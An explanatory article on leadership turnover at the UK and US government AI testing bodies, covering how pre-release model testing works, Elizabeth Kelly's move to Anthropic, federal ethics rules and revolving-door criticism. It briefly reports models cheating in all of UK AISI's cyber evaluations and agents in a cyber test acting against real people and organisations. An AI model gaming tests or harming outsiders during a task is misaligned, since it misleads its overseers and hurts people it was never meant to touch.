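# Leadership Turnover at Government AI Safety Institutes and Moves to AI Companies

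## What government AI testing bodies do and why their staff are hard to replace

An AI safety institute is a public body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, and reports the results to governments and the companies that built the models. The two best known are in Britain and the United States. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) dates from November 2023 and was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Its American counterpart, a center in the US Commerce Department, has been renamed twice over about the same period. It was first the US AI Safety Institute, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by October 2026 the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

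Both bodies concentrate on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Both are young and have already lost leaders, some to AI companies. Whether such departures do lasting harm depends on how the testing works and how much of it a successor can learn from the files.

### Founding and legal position

Rishi Sunak's government launched UK AISI within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Three months later, the institute said it aimed to keep progress in frontier AI from catching the UK off guard (AI Safety Institute, 2024). It had about two dozen researchers at the time. By 2026 it had roughly 200 staff, over 100 of them technical, according to *Director AISI*, the AI Security Institute's advertisement for one of its two top jobs.

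The institute's place in Whitehall has become unclear. Prime Minister Andy Burnham merged DSIT with the business department in July 2026, according to Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026). In September ministers conceded that parts of the old department still had no home, according to Koopman's *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (2026). At the end of November, the web page for *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), by the institute's two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, still listed DSIT as the institute's parent department.

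The US center belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement science. President Biden directed its creation so that the department could carry out its duties under his 2023 executive order on AI, according to the Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director, said the center was not a regulator because the technology was so new and changed so fast that her staff had to stay nimble, according to CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), a think-tank interview transcript. The only binding duty that Biden's order placed on developers was to report on their largest models and the safety tests they ran, and a different Commerce bureau was responsible for that reporting. The center gets only $10 million a year, about an eighth of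 UK AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

Neither body can license a model or stop its release. UK AISI's founders called it "not a regulator", disclaimed responsibility for companies' release decisions, and said they did not aim to declare any system safe. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that its staff could not demand to see a model without new legislation. It also recounts, from press reports, how quickly access that depends on goodwill can be lost. In September 2026 the White House asked the leading companies to keep new models from UK AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and 17 days passed before the British testers regained access.

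The American testing framework is voluntary too. The White House finished it in August 2026 but did not publish it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). That October, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, asked developers not to release systems whose risks they could not control, but did not require it (Cabinet Office, 2026, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*).

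### One test, from agreement to report

The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024, describes its staff's procedure in detail. Some of it has surely changed since then, but the order of work is probably the same.

Testing a model before its public release requires the developer's consent. In May 2026 the US center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow testing both before and after release. It had renegotiated earlier partnerships to fit new instructions from the commerce secretary, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. An agreement can therefore outlast the officials who signed it. But an agreement alone doesn't ensure that a company will hand over an unreleased model in good time when the law doesn't require it to. That takes people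 who know and trust each other, so the British government expects UK AISI's director to secure developers' cooperation personally while keeping the institute independent of them.

Testers also need more than the public version of a model. UK AISI's staff want a "helpful only" version, which answers requests that the released model would refuse, and the ability to switch off safeguards and fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen material). Otherwise they can't tell whether a model lacks a dangerous ability or its safeguards are hiding it. Developers often send the US center models with reduced safeguards, and its agreements allow for testing in classified environments. Agreements can set all these terms, but permission to see the material is given to individuals. UK AISI restricts information to named groups of staff who need to know it, and uses code names for each main company and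 each pre-deployment test. A successor with identical skills may still have to wait for a security clearance.

Testing bodies also have to choose which risks to study. UK AISI chose chemical and biological misuse, cyberattacks, effects on society such as manipulation, autonomous action, and the strength of safeguards, looking for the gravest potential harms and for areas where government has special expertise. For each, its staff try to build a risk model, which describes how some ability of the AI system could lead to real damage, and to set in advance the threshold at which a result should trigger action. A newcomer can read the risk model, but the judgement about which paths to damage are plausible is harder to hand over and often draws on secret information about who might attack and how. The US center relies on other agencies for much of that judgement. Kelly described calling on the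 defence and intelligence agencies for cyber expertise and on the homeland security, health and energy departments for biology, and the center now convenes a standing group of such experts, the TRAINS Taskforce. A new director inherits the taskforce but has to rebuild the working relationships with its members.

The tests vary in how much effort they take. Those that take the least are sets of questions, where a language model grades the answers against expert-written rubrics. Agent tests give the model tools and a job, often a "capture the flag" exercise in which it must find something hidden on a target computer. In expert red teaming, specialists probe the model by hand. Uplift studies measure whether people do a task better with the model than with existing tools such as a search engine. UK AISI planned to start with automated tests, which take one to two weeks including checks and reporting.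 If these showed a worrying jump in ability, it would spend another week or two on partly manual work, and if that turned up a serious finding, several weeks on full red teaming.

Before a model arrives, UK AISI's staff draft the methods, baselines, scoring and report structure, which they call preregistration. They write the tests in Inspect, the institute's free software framework, which several other national institutes also use. They can't fully preregister elicitation, the work of getting the best performance out of a model. They can write guidelines for it in advance, but they have to find the final prompts and settings by experiment once they have the model. If they do this badly, the model scores low and the report understates the danger. UK AISI's staff admitted in 2024 that they had "a long way to go" before they could claim to reach a model's ceiling. More recently, the AI Security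 Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* reported that merely raising the cap on an agent's computing changes its measured ability. Of the skills that testing requires, elicitation is probably the one most likely to leave with a departing tester.

Interpreting results depends more on records. A score means little until someone compares it with those of human experts, novices or earlier models, so a body that keeps its old results has an advantage over one that starts afresh. But staff must still judge how well a safe stand-in task represents a danger that nobody can test directly, and notice when a score is wrong. In July 2026 UK AISI's staff reported that they had found models cheating in every one of their cyber capability evaluations. A newcomer who didn't know to look for cheating would not have found it from a table of scores.

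Finally, the testers report what they found. They should tell the developer before release, while there is time to fix problems, and explain enough for the company to believe the finding without giving away the test. They also advise ministers and officials, but publish only part of the results because some of the material is too sensitive, as the AI Security Institute said in November 2024. A report template is easy to pass on to new staff. But neither body can order a fix, so a finding changes a model only if someone at the company is willing to talk to the testers and trusts them.

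### Where the testers come from

The skills that are hardest to write down are also the hardest to learn outside AI companies. Before a model's release, the developer's own staff work with it every day, while outsiders get only temporary access to the version without safeguards, if they get it at all. UK AISI says it needs regular technical talks with a developer's own evaluators because they have the most experience with the model.

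So governments recruit from the industry they test. UK AISI's third progress report, in February 2024, mentions leaders hired from Google DeepMind and Oxford. That year the institute asked the Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service hiring, for help on the grounds that the skills it needed "could not be found across government", according to the commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). Such candidates normally expect to start about a week after applying. The commission let the institute hire within set limits without the usual open competition, an exception meant for urgent needs and fixed periods.

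That speed comes with built-in turnover. The Civil Service Commission (2025) lists UK AISI's head of testing as a temporary appointment of 24 months from April 2025. Pay also encourages turnover. The AI Security Institute's *Director AISI* advertisement offered between £100,000 and £162,500 a year for the top administrative job, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that the institute pays less than the private sector.

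The US Department of Commerce named seven leaders for its new AI Safety Institute in early 2024. Only Paul Christiano's official biography, in the department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, mentions a job at a frontier AI developer. Christiano had run the language model alignment team at OpenAI, then founded a nonprofit and started an evaluation project that became part of METR, an independent evaluator. The other six leaders came from NIST, the White House, universities and other public agencies, but Christiano was the one hired to design and conduct the tests. Seven leaders' biographies are weak evidence about the rest of the staff. They do fit the idea that company experience matters most for hands-on testing, and that a testing body that refused to hire from the companies would struggle to fill those posts.

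### What a departure can damage

To evaluate models at all, a body needs skilled staff, model access, computing, money, clearances and some authority to act on results. Staff numbers and completed tests are rough measures of this testing capacity. *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, October 2026) puts UK AISI at over a hundred technical experts, in line with the job advertisement. The US center had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. A staff count doesn't show how many are veterans and how many are replacements in their second week, and a count of evaluations includes a month of red teaming and a quick automated run on equal terms.

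A testing body can keep its headcount and still lose its institutional memory, the knowledge of methods, past results and working relationships that survives when individuals leave. Outsiders can't observe this loss directly, so the best sign they have is whether agreements with developers and partner institutes stay in use under new staff. By that measure, the British and American bodies have maintained their partnership fairly well. They jointly tested an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model in late 2024, and in July 2026, after both bodies had been renamed, they published a joint assessment of the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

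A testing body can lose credibility with outsiders even when its testing is as good as ever. Published reports are the sign to watch, because outsiders can't check unpublished findings. UK AISI was still publishing steadily in October 2026, and that autumn it published an account of a failure in its own cyber testing, in which AI agents acted against real people and organisations. ABC News reported that the US center had stopped publishing by then.

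### Four kinds of exit

The damage also depends on where people go. A tester who joins a company whose models they tested takes along confidential knowledge of how the government tests models, and perhaps of rivals' unreleased systems. UK AISI keeps the details of its methods secret so that nobody can game them. The move also hurts the institute's credibility, because freedom from conflicts of interest is a large part of the case for outside testing, and people may question findings from the months before the move. But the company gains someone who understands the government's concerns, and voluntary testing depends on that kind of familiarity.

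When someone leaves for a nonprofit such as METR, the government still loses their work as an employee, but their skill remains available for independent testing. They can also collaborate with their former colleagues, as METR did when UK AISI prepared its demonstrations for the Bletchley summit, though probably without the same clearance or access to models.

When an official takes another government post, the government can still draw on that person's knowledge, but the testing body may still be weakened by the departure. In October 2026 the Trump administration was planning to move three senior officials from the US center to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information. Testers who answer to a president's staff may find it harder to convince the public that politics has not influenced their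 results.

Leaders have the least time for a handover when they are removed or resign after a change of political direction. In April 2026 the Commerce Department's center got a new director, who left within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. A director who leaves after a few days takes little technical knowledge with him, but each new director has to start relationships with developers again, and the turnover weakens confidence that directors are chosen for their competence.

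Some departures fit more than one description. An official may resign when a new administration arrives and join an AI company a few weeks later, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether politics or the job offer prompted the resignation.

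## Elizabeth Kelly: from directing the US institute to working at Anthropic

Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US center, stepped down on 5 February 2025, sixteen days after President Trump revoked the executive order that had led to the center's creation. By the end of March she was probably working for Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and was one of the first two companies to let the center test its models before release.

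### Her government career and the 2024 agreements

Kelly came to AI testing from economic policy. According to NIST's *Elizabeth Kelly* (2024), she has degrees in law and comparative social policy, and worked in the Obama White House and at United Income, a financial technology start-up that Capital One bought. After working on Biden's transition team, she joined the National Economic Council, the president's economic policy staff, where she worked on financial regulation and technology. There she led efforts on the domestic parts of Biden's 2023 AI order, which dealt with competition, privacy, workers and consumers.

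Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, named Kelly director on 7 February 2024. The Department of Commerce put Kelly in charge of running the center and coordinating with other agencies, while Elham Tabassi, a senior NIST scientist, led the technical programmes, including model evaluations. When Kelly left, the center therefore lost a manager who had dealt with the companies and allied governments, not someone who tested models. Her ties to the White House had already become much less useful when the administration changed.

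The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, were the main achievement of her year. The center announced both on 29 August 2024 in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, and Kelly called them "just the start". Each company signed a memorandum of understanding, a written statement of how two parties intend to work together. The center would get access to each company's major new models before and after their public release, and would work with the company on measuring the models' abilities and risks and on reducing those risks. It also planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies, together with UK AISI.

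Both companies had already made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in 2023 and joined the center's consortium on testing guidelines in February 2024, according to SC Media. Anthropic had also publicly called for an extra $15 million for NIST's AI work in 2023, before the center had a director. The company evidently wanted a well-funded government tester regardless of who ran it, which explains why it signed without assuming a private understanding with Kelly. But the same history means that Kelly and her future employer already agreed on many policy questions, and some of her critics object to that agreement more than to any particular favour.

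Kelly announced her departure in a LinkedIn post, Reuters reported. "I am confident that AISI's future is bright," she wrote. Reuters quoted no reason for her leaving. At the time, Trump had not revealed his plans for the institute, which later continued under other directors and names.

### The job at Anthropic

Kelly's exact start date at Anthropic is uncertain. The best evidence is one line in a 2025 political gossip column in The Daily Beast. *Biden Staffers Find Powerful New Home to Keep Up Fight Against Trump* says she joined in March "after two years in the White House". She actually spent the end of her time in government at the Commerce Department, so the month may also be wrong. If she did join in March, she started 24 to 54 days after her last day at the center.

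Kelly is Anthropic's Head of Beneficial Deployments. In *At Anthropic, we believe that AI can increase nonprofit capacity*, Kelly (2025) wrote that she was drawn to the company because AI's benefits should reach beyond the richest and most technically expert organisations. She was also drawn by its status as a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose alongside profit. Her article describes almost 100 nonprofits that had worked with Anthropic over the previous year. One of them, the Epilepsy Foundation, uses Claude to support patients at any hour.

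Anthropic's *Beneficial Deployments* lists four fields for the team: global health, life sciences, economic mobility and education. Partners get Claude free or at a discount, with help from Anthropic's engineers. The partners include health ministries abroad and American states such as Maryland, where the team is trying to make public benefits easier to claim. The team's listed tasks do not include lobbying or testing frontier models for dangerous abilities.

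### What the law restricted

No federal law stopped Kelly from taking this job, even within weeks. The rules mostly limit whom a former official may contact on an employer's behalf. The main ones are in section 207 of the federal criminal code, *Restrictions on former officers, employees, and elected officials*. Four of its restrictions could matter to someone in her position.

The permanent restriction covers matters that an official worked on personally and substantially, and that involved specific outside parties at the time. These include a contract, a grant or an investigation of one company, but not a rule for the whole industry. The U.S. Code bars former officials from ever contacting a federal employee about such a matter on someone else's behalf "with the intent to influence". The August 2024 memorandum with Anthropic almost certainly qualifies, as long as Kelly took a substantial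 part in negotiating it, which would be normal for a director. She may not, for example, ask a NIST official for easier terms for Anthropic under that agreement, or lobby officials on Anthropic's behalf about the memorandum with OpenAI.

The "permanent" bar lasts only as long as the matter it covers. The center has since renegotiated its older partnerships, and lawyers could argue over whether a rewritten agreement is still the same matter. The bar also restricts only contact with officials, not advice to colleagues. Kelly could lawfully explain to Anthropic's government relations staff how NIST makes decisions, and one of them could then contact officials there. Separate rules on confidential information cover anything she may have learned about OpenAI's unreleased models.

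The two-year restriction is wider in one respect, because it covers matters with specific parties that were pending under an official's responsibility during her last year in office, even if she never worked on them. For the head of a small center, that means nearly all its dealings with named companies. If Kelly left the joint American and British test of an Anthropic model in late 2024 entirely to the technical staff, for example, the permanent restriction does not apply to it. But the two-year restriction still bars her, until 5 February 2027, from contacting federal officials on Anthropic's behalf to influence how they handle that test.

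Senior officials also face a one-year cooling-off period after leaving office, during which the law restricts certain contacts with their former agency only. The restriction covers any matter on which they seek official action, including general policy. Whether Kelly counted as "senior" depends largely on her pay. The usual threshold is 86.5 per cent of the salary for the second-highest grade of top federal officials.

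Whom Kelly could lobby depended on how much of the government counted as her "former agency." A notice in the Federal Register (2008) made NIST a separate component of the Commerce Department for this purpose, at the department's request. The Code of Federal Regulations lists the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, as another separate component. So in the spring of 2025, Kelly could not have asked NIST on Anthropic's behalf to change a draft testing guideline, but she could have asked the bureau to tighten its controls on AI chips.

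The one-year bar extends to any agency where a senior official served during her final year in government. Kelly left government on 5 February 2025, and Commerce's announcement of 7 February 2024 still described her White House job in the present tense. She may therefore have spent the first few days of her final year on the president's staff, in which case the bar probably also covered lobbying White House staff. Either way, it expired on 5 February 2026.

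Another one-year rule forbids former senior officials from representing or advising a foreign government with the aim of influencing US officials. Kelly's team works with foreign health ministries, but the rule would apply only if she helped a ministry influence US officials, for example to obtain American funding, and not if she helped it use Claude in its clinics. Most of her team's work, as Anthropic describes it, falls outside section 207 altogether because it involves charities, schools and state or foreign governments instead of federal officials.

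#### Looking for a job while in office

The stricter duties apply before an official leaves. Federal criminal law forbids government employees to take part in matters that affect the finances of a company they are negotiating with for a job. Ethics rules in the Code of Federal Regulations also require employees to recuse themselves from such matters while they are looking for a job with the company, even if negotiations have not begun. The duty to recuse arises when the employee knows the matter would have a "direct and predictable" effect on the prospective employer.

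How the recusal rules would have applied to Kelly depends on when she and Anthropic were first in contact about a job, which isn't public. If, hypothetically, they first discussed one on 10 February 2025, she was already a private citizen and the rules never applied. If instead a recruiter had written to her in December 2024 and she had replied that she would be glad to talk after the inauguration, she would already have been seeking employment, because the ethics rules don't treat putting off a conversation as turning it down. From then on, she would have had to recuse herself from the testing of Anthropic's models and from any feedback to the company about them. She might also have had to recuse herself from some decisions about OpenAI, if they would directly affect Anthropic's business.

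Officials who must publicly disclose their finances must also notify their ethics office within three business days of starting to negotiate for a private job, and file a recusal statement if there is a conflict of interest.

#### The pledge that lapsed

Biden had also required his appointees to sign an ethics pledge that went further than the statute. It lengthened the cooling-off period for senior appointees from one year to two and extended it to senior White House staff. It barred them for a year from helping with lobbying behind the scenes, which section 207 allows. It also barred appointees from lobbying political appointees in the executive branch for two years or until the end of the administration, whichever came later.

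Trump revoked the order behind the pledge on 20 January 2025, along with more than 60 others, according to State and Federal Communications' *Biden's Ethics Executive Order for Appointees Revoked* (2025). If Kelly had signed the pledge, as White House appointees had to, it probably stopped binding her then, because the order also provided the means of enforcing it. She left office sixteen days later, when the pledge's limits on lobbying would have taken effect. They would have covered lobbying of NIST until February 2027, whereas the statute alone covered most of that lobbying only until February 2026.

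Kelly's ethics records would resolve most of the remaining uncertainty by showing her pay and type of appointment, when she first spoke with Anthropic, and any recusal or notice she filed. Without them, outsiders can tell which rules might have applied to her, but not whether those rules required her to do anything. A missing record is not evidence of a breach, because she may have followed every rule or had no contact with Anthropic until she left.

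### What Anthropic gained by hiring former officials

Critics of the revolving door, the movement of people between public bodies and the companies they deal with, complain that companies use it to buy influence. The Revolving Door Project, a progressive watchdog group, makes this complaint about the AI industry and keeps a running count of former senior Biden officials at AI companies. Its *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) counted 98 as of 3 August 2026. Nine days later, its *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026) put the number at "over 100" and counted 22 at OpenAI, 14 at Anthropic, 9 at Meta and 3 at Palantir.

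The group's researchers searched for former officials who now work for AI companies or sit on their boards, judged seniority from titles and duties, and checked careers against biographies and government records. They define the industry broadly, to include chip makers, lobbying groups, consultancies with AI clients, and venture capital firms that prominently invest in AI start-ups. The four companies above account for fewer than half of the people counted. The count has no baseline, so it can't show whether AI companies hired more than their share of the thousands who left government when Biden did.

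More important for Kelly's case, the method classifies employers, not jobs. One of the nine people at Meta manages a child safety project. Others do work much closer to the group's concern. Joel Meyer held several senior posts at the Department of Homeland Security and now runs Anthropic's business with federal civilian agencies. Katrina Mulligan went from the Defense Department to heading OpenAI's national security partnerships with the government. The newsletter does not mention Kelly, although some of the 14 people it counts at Anthropic came from the Commerce Department.

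The Revolving Door Project worries most about the next Democratic administration. It argues that former officials bring companies inside knowledge now and may later return to high office with the industry's outlook, so a future president should keep them out of senior posts, especially those that deal with AI policy or procurement. This is a more plausible account of what Anthropic might gain than the idea that it hired them for access to the administration in office, since the hires seem to have hurt that access in 2025. They had "aggravated" Trump officials who worked on AI, according to two people who spoke to The Information. That June, Anthropic came close to choosing a Republican as its head of government relations but promoted a former Obama official instead.

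David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, voiced this irritation publicly in October 2025. He wrote that Anthropic was running a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a rush of state AI laws, as Pietsch reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025). That post was about the company's policy campaigns. On 1 March 2026, two days after Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, Sacks posted about its staff. Replying to a video in which the investor Marc Andreessen attacked Biden's AI policy, he asked his followers to guess where "those Biden AI staffers" went as soon as the administration ended, and answered that it was Anthropic. The post drew nearly 60 million views, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative media-monitoring group.

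Sacks explained what he meant by capture on a podcast later that month, after he had left his White House job. As MRC Free Speech America quoted him, he objected that Anthropic wants companies to need Washington's permission to release models or sell AI chips abroad, which would shut out new competitors and protect large ones. Regulatory capture usually means that a public body comes to serve the industry it oversees. In Sacks's account, the officials and the company shared a programme of heavy regulation, and the hires are a sign of this. He fears that former officials will help Anthropic impose rules. The Revolving Door Project has the opposite concern, that they will help AI companies escape regulation.

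Sacks was right that several of Biden's AI advisers went to Anthropic. The Daily Beast lists Tarun Chhabra, who had coordinated technology policy at the National Security Council, and Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, who became an outside adviser to the company. But the Revolving Door Project found more former Biden officials at OpenAI than at Anthropic. Its figures cover all senior staff, not only those who worked on AI, so they don't refute Sacks, but they make it harder to treat such hiring as peculiar to Anthropic.

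Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered the October criticism partly by pointing out that the company had also hired senior former Trump officials, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash* (2025). In the same statement, he cited its offer of Claude to the whole federal government for $1. This is a fair reply to the charge of partisanship, but it doesn't address a watchdog's objection to companies recruiting from both parties. Anthropic also has more direct ways to seek influence. In the first half of 2026, it spent $3.53 million on federal lobbying and a further $1.54 million on outside firms, one of them with links to Trump, according to the Revolving Door Project.

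The best defence of Kelly's move is the job she took. Giving charities discounted software is very different from lobbying NIST, and if Anthropic had wanted her mainly for her contacts at the center, it could have put her in a policy role. But the work also serves the company's interests, because it puts Claude into schools, health systems and state agencies and earns goodwill among people whose opinions matter to governments. The team's partners include RAISE US, a retraining nonprofit that Raimondo, who appointed Kelly as director, now helps to lead. That may well have nothing to do with their time at Commerce, but it shows how former colleagues can meet again through private work without anyone lobbying a federal official.

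Scarce expertise is a good defence for hands-on testers who move to AI companies, but a weaker one for Kelly, whose experience was in economic policy, management and negotiation. Those skills suit her present job, but many other employers could have used them. The Revolving Door Project makes this point about former officials in general, saying that the private sector is "not just AI".

### Whether she favoured Anthropic in office

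The other complaint about the revolving door is that officials go easy on a company while they still hold power over it, because they hope to work there. Researchers have mostly looked for this effect at older and larger agencies, and their results can't show what one director did. There is no public evidence that Kelly went easy on Anthropic. Sacks didn't name an official or a decision in his March post, and the Revolving Door Project didn't accuse the center of treating Anthropic gently in its newsletter.

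The record of the agreements is weak evidence against favouritism. Anthropic and OpenAI, its largest rival, signed on the same day, and NIST described the same access for both. The center and UK AISI then jointly tested one model from each company in late 2024. A director who wanted to please Anthropic would have had little reason to give OpenAI equal standing as a partner. But a press release would not show whether the detailed terms differed, or whether the testers pushed one company's model harder or told that company about its faults more bluntly. Checking this would require the memoranda, the full test reports, and the date on which Kelly and Anthropic first discussed a job.

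The center was not a regulator, so she also could not grant licences or waive penalties. She could have influenced which tests the center chose, how it worded the results and how hard it pressed a developer to fix a problem. These are matters of judgement, and a small bias in them would be hard for outsiders to notice.

Her reason for leaving is equally hard to establish. The change of administration would have been enough to explain her resignation in February 2025, even without a job offer. Trump had revoked the order that gave the center its tasks, and a Biden adviser who had helped to shape that order could not expect to keep running the center for long. But the change of administration does not explain why she chose a company whose models her staff had tested a few months before. An official who took more care over appearances might have waited longer or gone elsewhere, though neither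 section 207 nor the lapsed pledge would have required either.

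## The US institute after the 2025 change of administration

The US center had no permanent director for about fourteen months after Elizabeth Kelly resigned in February 2025. During that time the Trump administration planned to dismiss the center's newest staff, changed its name and rewrote its mission. Its staff continued testing models, although Fortune (2025) had called the institute "effectively done for" fifteen days after Kelly left.

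### Who ran the center

During the vacancy, the center answered to Craig Burkhardt, a technology lawyer who joined NIST in January 2025 as deputy director and immediately became the agency's acting head. Press accounts disagree about who led the center in this period, and some name David Sacks, then the president's AI adviser, but NIST's records don't support that. Burkhardt introduced himself to NIST's outside advisory committee a week after Kelly left, according to NIST's *Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology Minutes, February 12, 2025* (2025). Axios (2025) expected his temporary authority to run out around August, but he was still acting director in March 2026, according to NIST's *Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology Minutes, March 27, 2026* (2026).

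Burkhardt oversaw the center along with the rest of NIST, but he doesn't seem to have been its acting director. His official biography, NIST's *Craig Burkhardt* (2025), lists no post at the center. The Commerce Department treats the two roles as separate. When a later director resigned in 2026, a spokesperson told CyberScoop that NIST's new head would "continue to oversee" the center and would also become its acting director. Probably nobody was acting director between February 2025 and April 2026, when the department chose a permanent director.

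It is harder to tell who managed the daily work. A week after the center was renamed in June 2025, the head of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory told the advisory committee how a planned AI programme would work with the center, and NIST's *Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology Minutes, June 10-11, 2025* (2025) list no speakers from the center. By March 2026 its chief of staff, Andrew Kane, was presenting its work and was probably its most senior full-time manager.

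Sacks may well have influenced the center's priorities from the White House, but he did not run it. Burkhardt told the committee that he had concentrated on operations rather than NIST's long-term scientific agenda. The center had no director either, and its agenda came largely from the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025.

### The dismissals

Most of the early alarm concerned probationary employees, who are usually new to their jobs and easier to dismiss. The center was only about a year old, so it had reason to expect heavy losses. On 19 February 2025, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that every probationary employee at NIST was preparing for dismissal and that the institute was "gutted". Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) put the number at up to roughly 500 and noted that some staff had received verbal notice, but that officials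 had not settled the final scope. Lawfare later gave the planned figure as 497, which would have been about one in seven of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees.

On 3 March the Commerce Department dismissed 73 people. Of these, 42 were connected to the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that funds American semiconductor manufacturing. Axios (2025) reported that the 42 worked in NIST's semiconductor offices and that the cuts included no technical staff. If so, at most 31 of those dismissed could have worked at the AI center, and none of them tested models.

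Nextgov's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025) described the same 42 as people hired under the act's provisions, which also let NIST recruit specialists in other critical technologies, so a few of them may have worked on AI. Neither outlet reported how many people the center lost, but the mass dismissal that reporters expected in February did not happen.

People also left NIST without being dismissed. The agency was under a hiring freeze in February 2025, and by June its advisers were discussing what staff departures meant for the budget. Axios noted that science and technology staff could easily find private work and might not want to return to government. A tester who resigned in February after hearing that the whole team would be dismissed would not be counted among the 73. Such resignations may have harmed the center more than the dismissals did, but NIST's published minutes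 don't include separate staff figures for the center.

The center was soon recruiting again. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invited AI experts to apply for federal jobs or come as guest researchers to help carry out the Action Plan. In March 2026 NIST was still asking its advisory committee how to recruit talented AI researchers faster, so recruiting had probably not been easy.

### Where the 2024 leaders went

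Paul Christiano, the head of AI safety, stayed. His departure would have damaged the testing most directly, because he ran it. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, describes his government experience at the center as "spanning two administrations."

He stayed in full-time testing until August 2026, when he returned to lead the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit he had founded. The next month he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and its safety and security committee. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he would sit on the boards of both the nonprofit and the company, but he is only a non-voting observer at the company.

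Unlike Kelly, who had left the government before she joined Anthropic, Christiano remained a senior technical adviser at NIST when he took the board seat. He agreed to recuse himself at NIST from matters involving OpenAI and from model evaluations. His recusal keeps him out of decisions about OpenAI and its rivals, but he still knows how the government tests their models. It also prevents him from doing the work the center hired him to do.

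Mark Latonero also stayed for a while. His NIST staff page (*Mark Latonero*, 2022), last updated in August 2025, lists him as head of international engagement under the center's new name.

There is less evidence about the other four. Mara Campbell had been acting chief operating officer and chief of staff, and Kane was chief of staff by March 2026. The Department of Commerce had introduced Adam Russell, the chief vision officer, as the director of an AI division at the University of Southern California, and Rob Reich, a senior adviser, as a Stanford professor on public service leave. Both could return to academic work, and Reich's leave suggests that his stay was always going to be short.

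If Elham Tabassi, the chief technology officer, left, she was the most serious loss, because she led the technical programmes and had also been NIST's chief AI adviser, according to ANSI's *Advancing AI Initiatives, Secretary of Commerce Announces Key Executive Leadership* (2024). She was not among the four officials who presented NIST's AI work in March 2026, nor on the attendance list. She had probably left by then, though her absence doesn't prove it.

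There is no sign that any of these six leaders joined an AI company before April 2026. The change of administration and the end of temporary appointments probably caused more departures in this period than job offers from AI companies did.

### From safety institute to standards center

Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, announced the change from the AI Safety Institute to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June 2025. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* called the new body "pro-innovation, pro-science". According to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026), Lutnick complained that others had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". But he also promised that the center would keep commercial AI secure by national security standards.

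The table compares the tasks that the Department of Commerce gave the institute's leaders in 2024 with the renamed center's tasks. The center's tasks come from slides by NIST (2025, 2026) and a copy of the center's web page on Longterm Wiki.

| Area | 2024 | After June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Model testing | Frontier models, especially abilities that matter to national security | The same, with more attention to Chinese models and security against attack |
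| Companies | Guidance on testing models and reducing their risks | Industry's main government contact for testing and joint research |
| Other countries | Shared approaches to testing and standards through a network of institutes | Opposition to "burdensome" foreign regulation, and American dominance of AI standards |
| Wider public | A senior adviser to bring in civil society groups | Support for the spread of AI through the economy |

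In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Chris MacKenzie of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission. MacKenzie was right about the testing. In March 2026 the center was still part of NIST and still assessing models for dangerous abilities in cyberattack, chemistry and biology, the sort of national security work that Christiano had joined to do in 2024.

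The reasons for the work had changed more. None of the five focus areas that NIST listed in March 2026 mentions safety. They include encouraging the use of American AI at home and abroad, tracking competition with China, and protecting American systems from adversaries. The Action Plan directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on managing AI risks, and called for research into whether Chinese models repeat the Chinese Communist Party's talking points.

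The center has instructions to promote American AI, so it has an interest in how American AI compares with Chinese AI. That gives outsiders a good reason to check its methods, though it doesn't make its measurements wrong.

### What the center tested

The agreements with developers survived the change of administration. In March 2026 the center had memoranda of understanding with three frontier companies, as well as with UK AISI and the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies. The memoranda provided access to models and allowed both sides to share results in confidence. They also waived the companies' terms of service, which would otherwise have barred testers from trying to break a model's safeguards.

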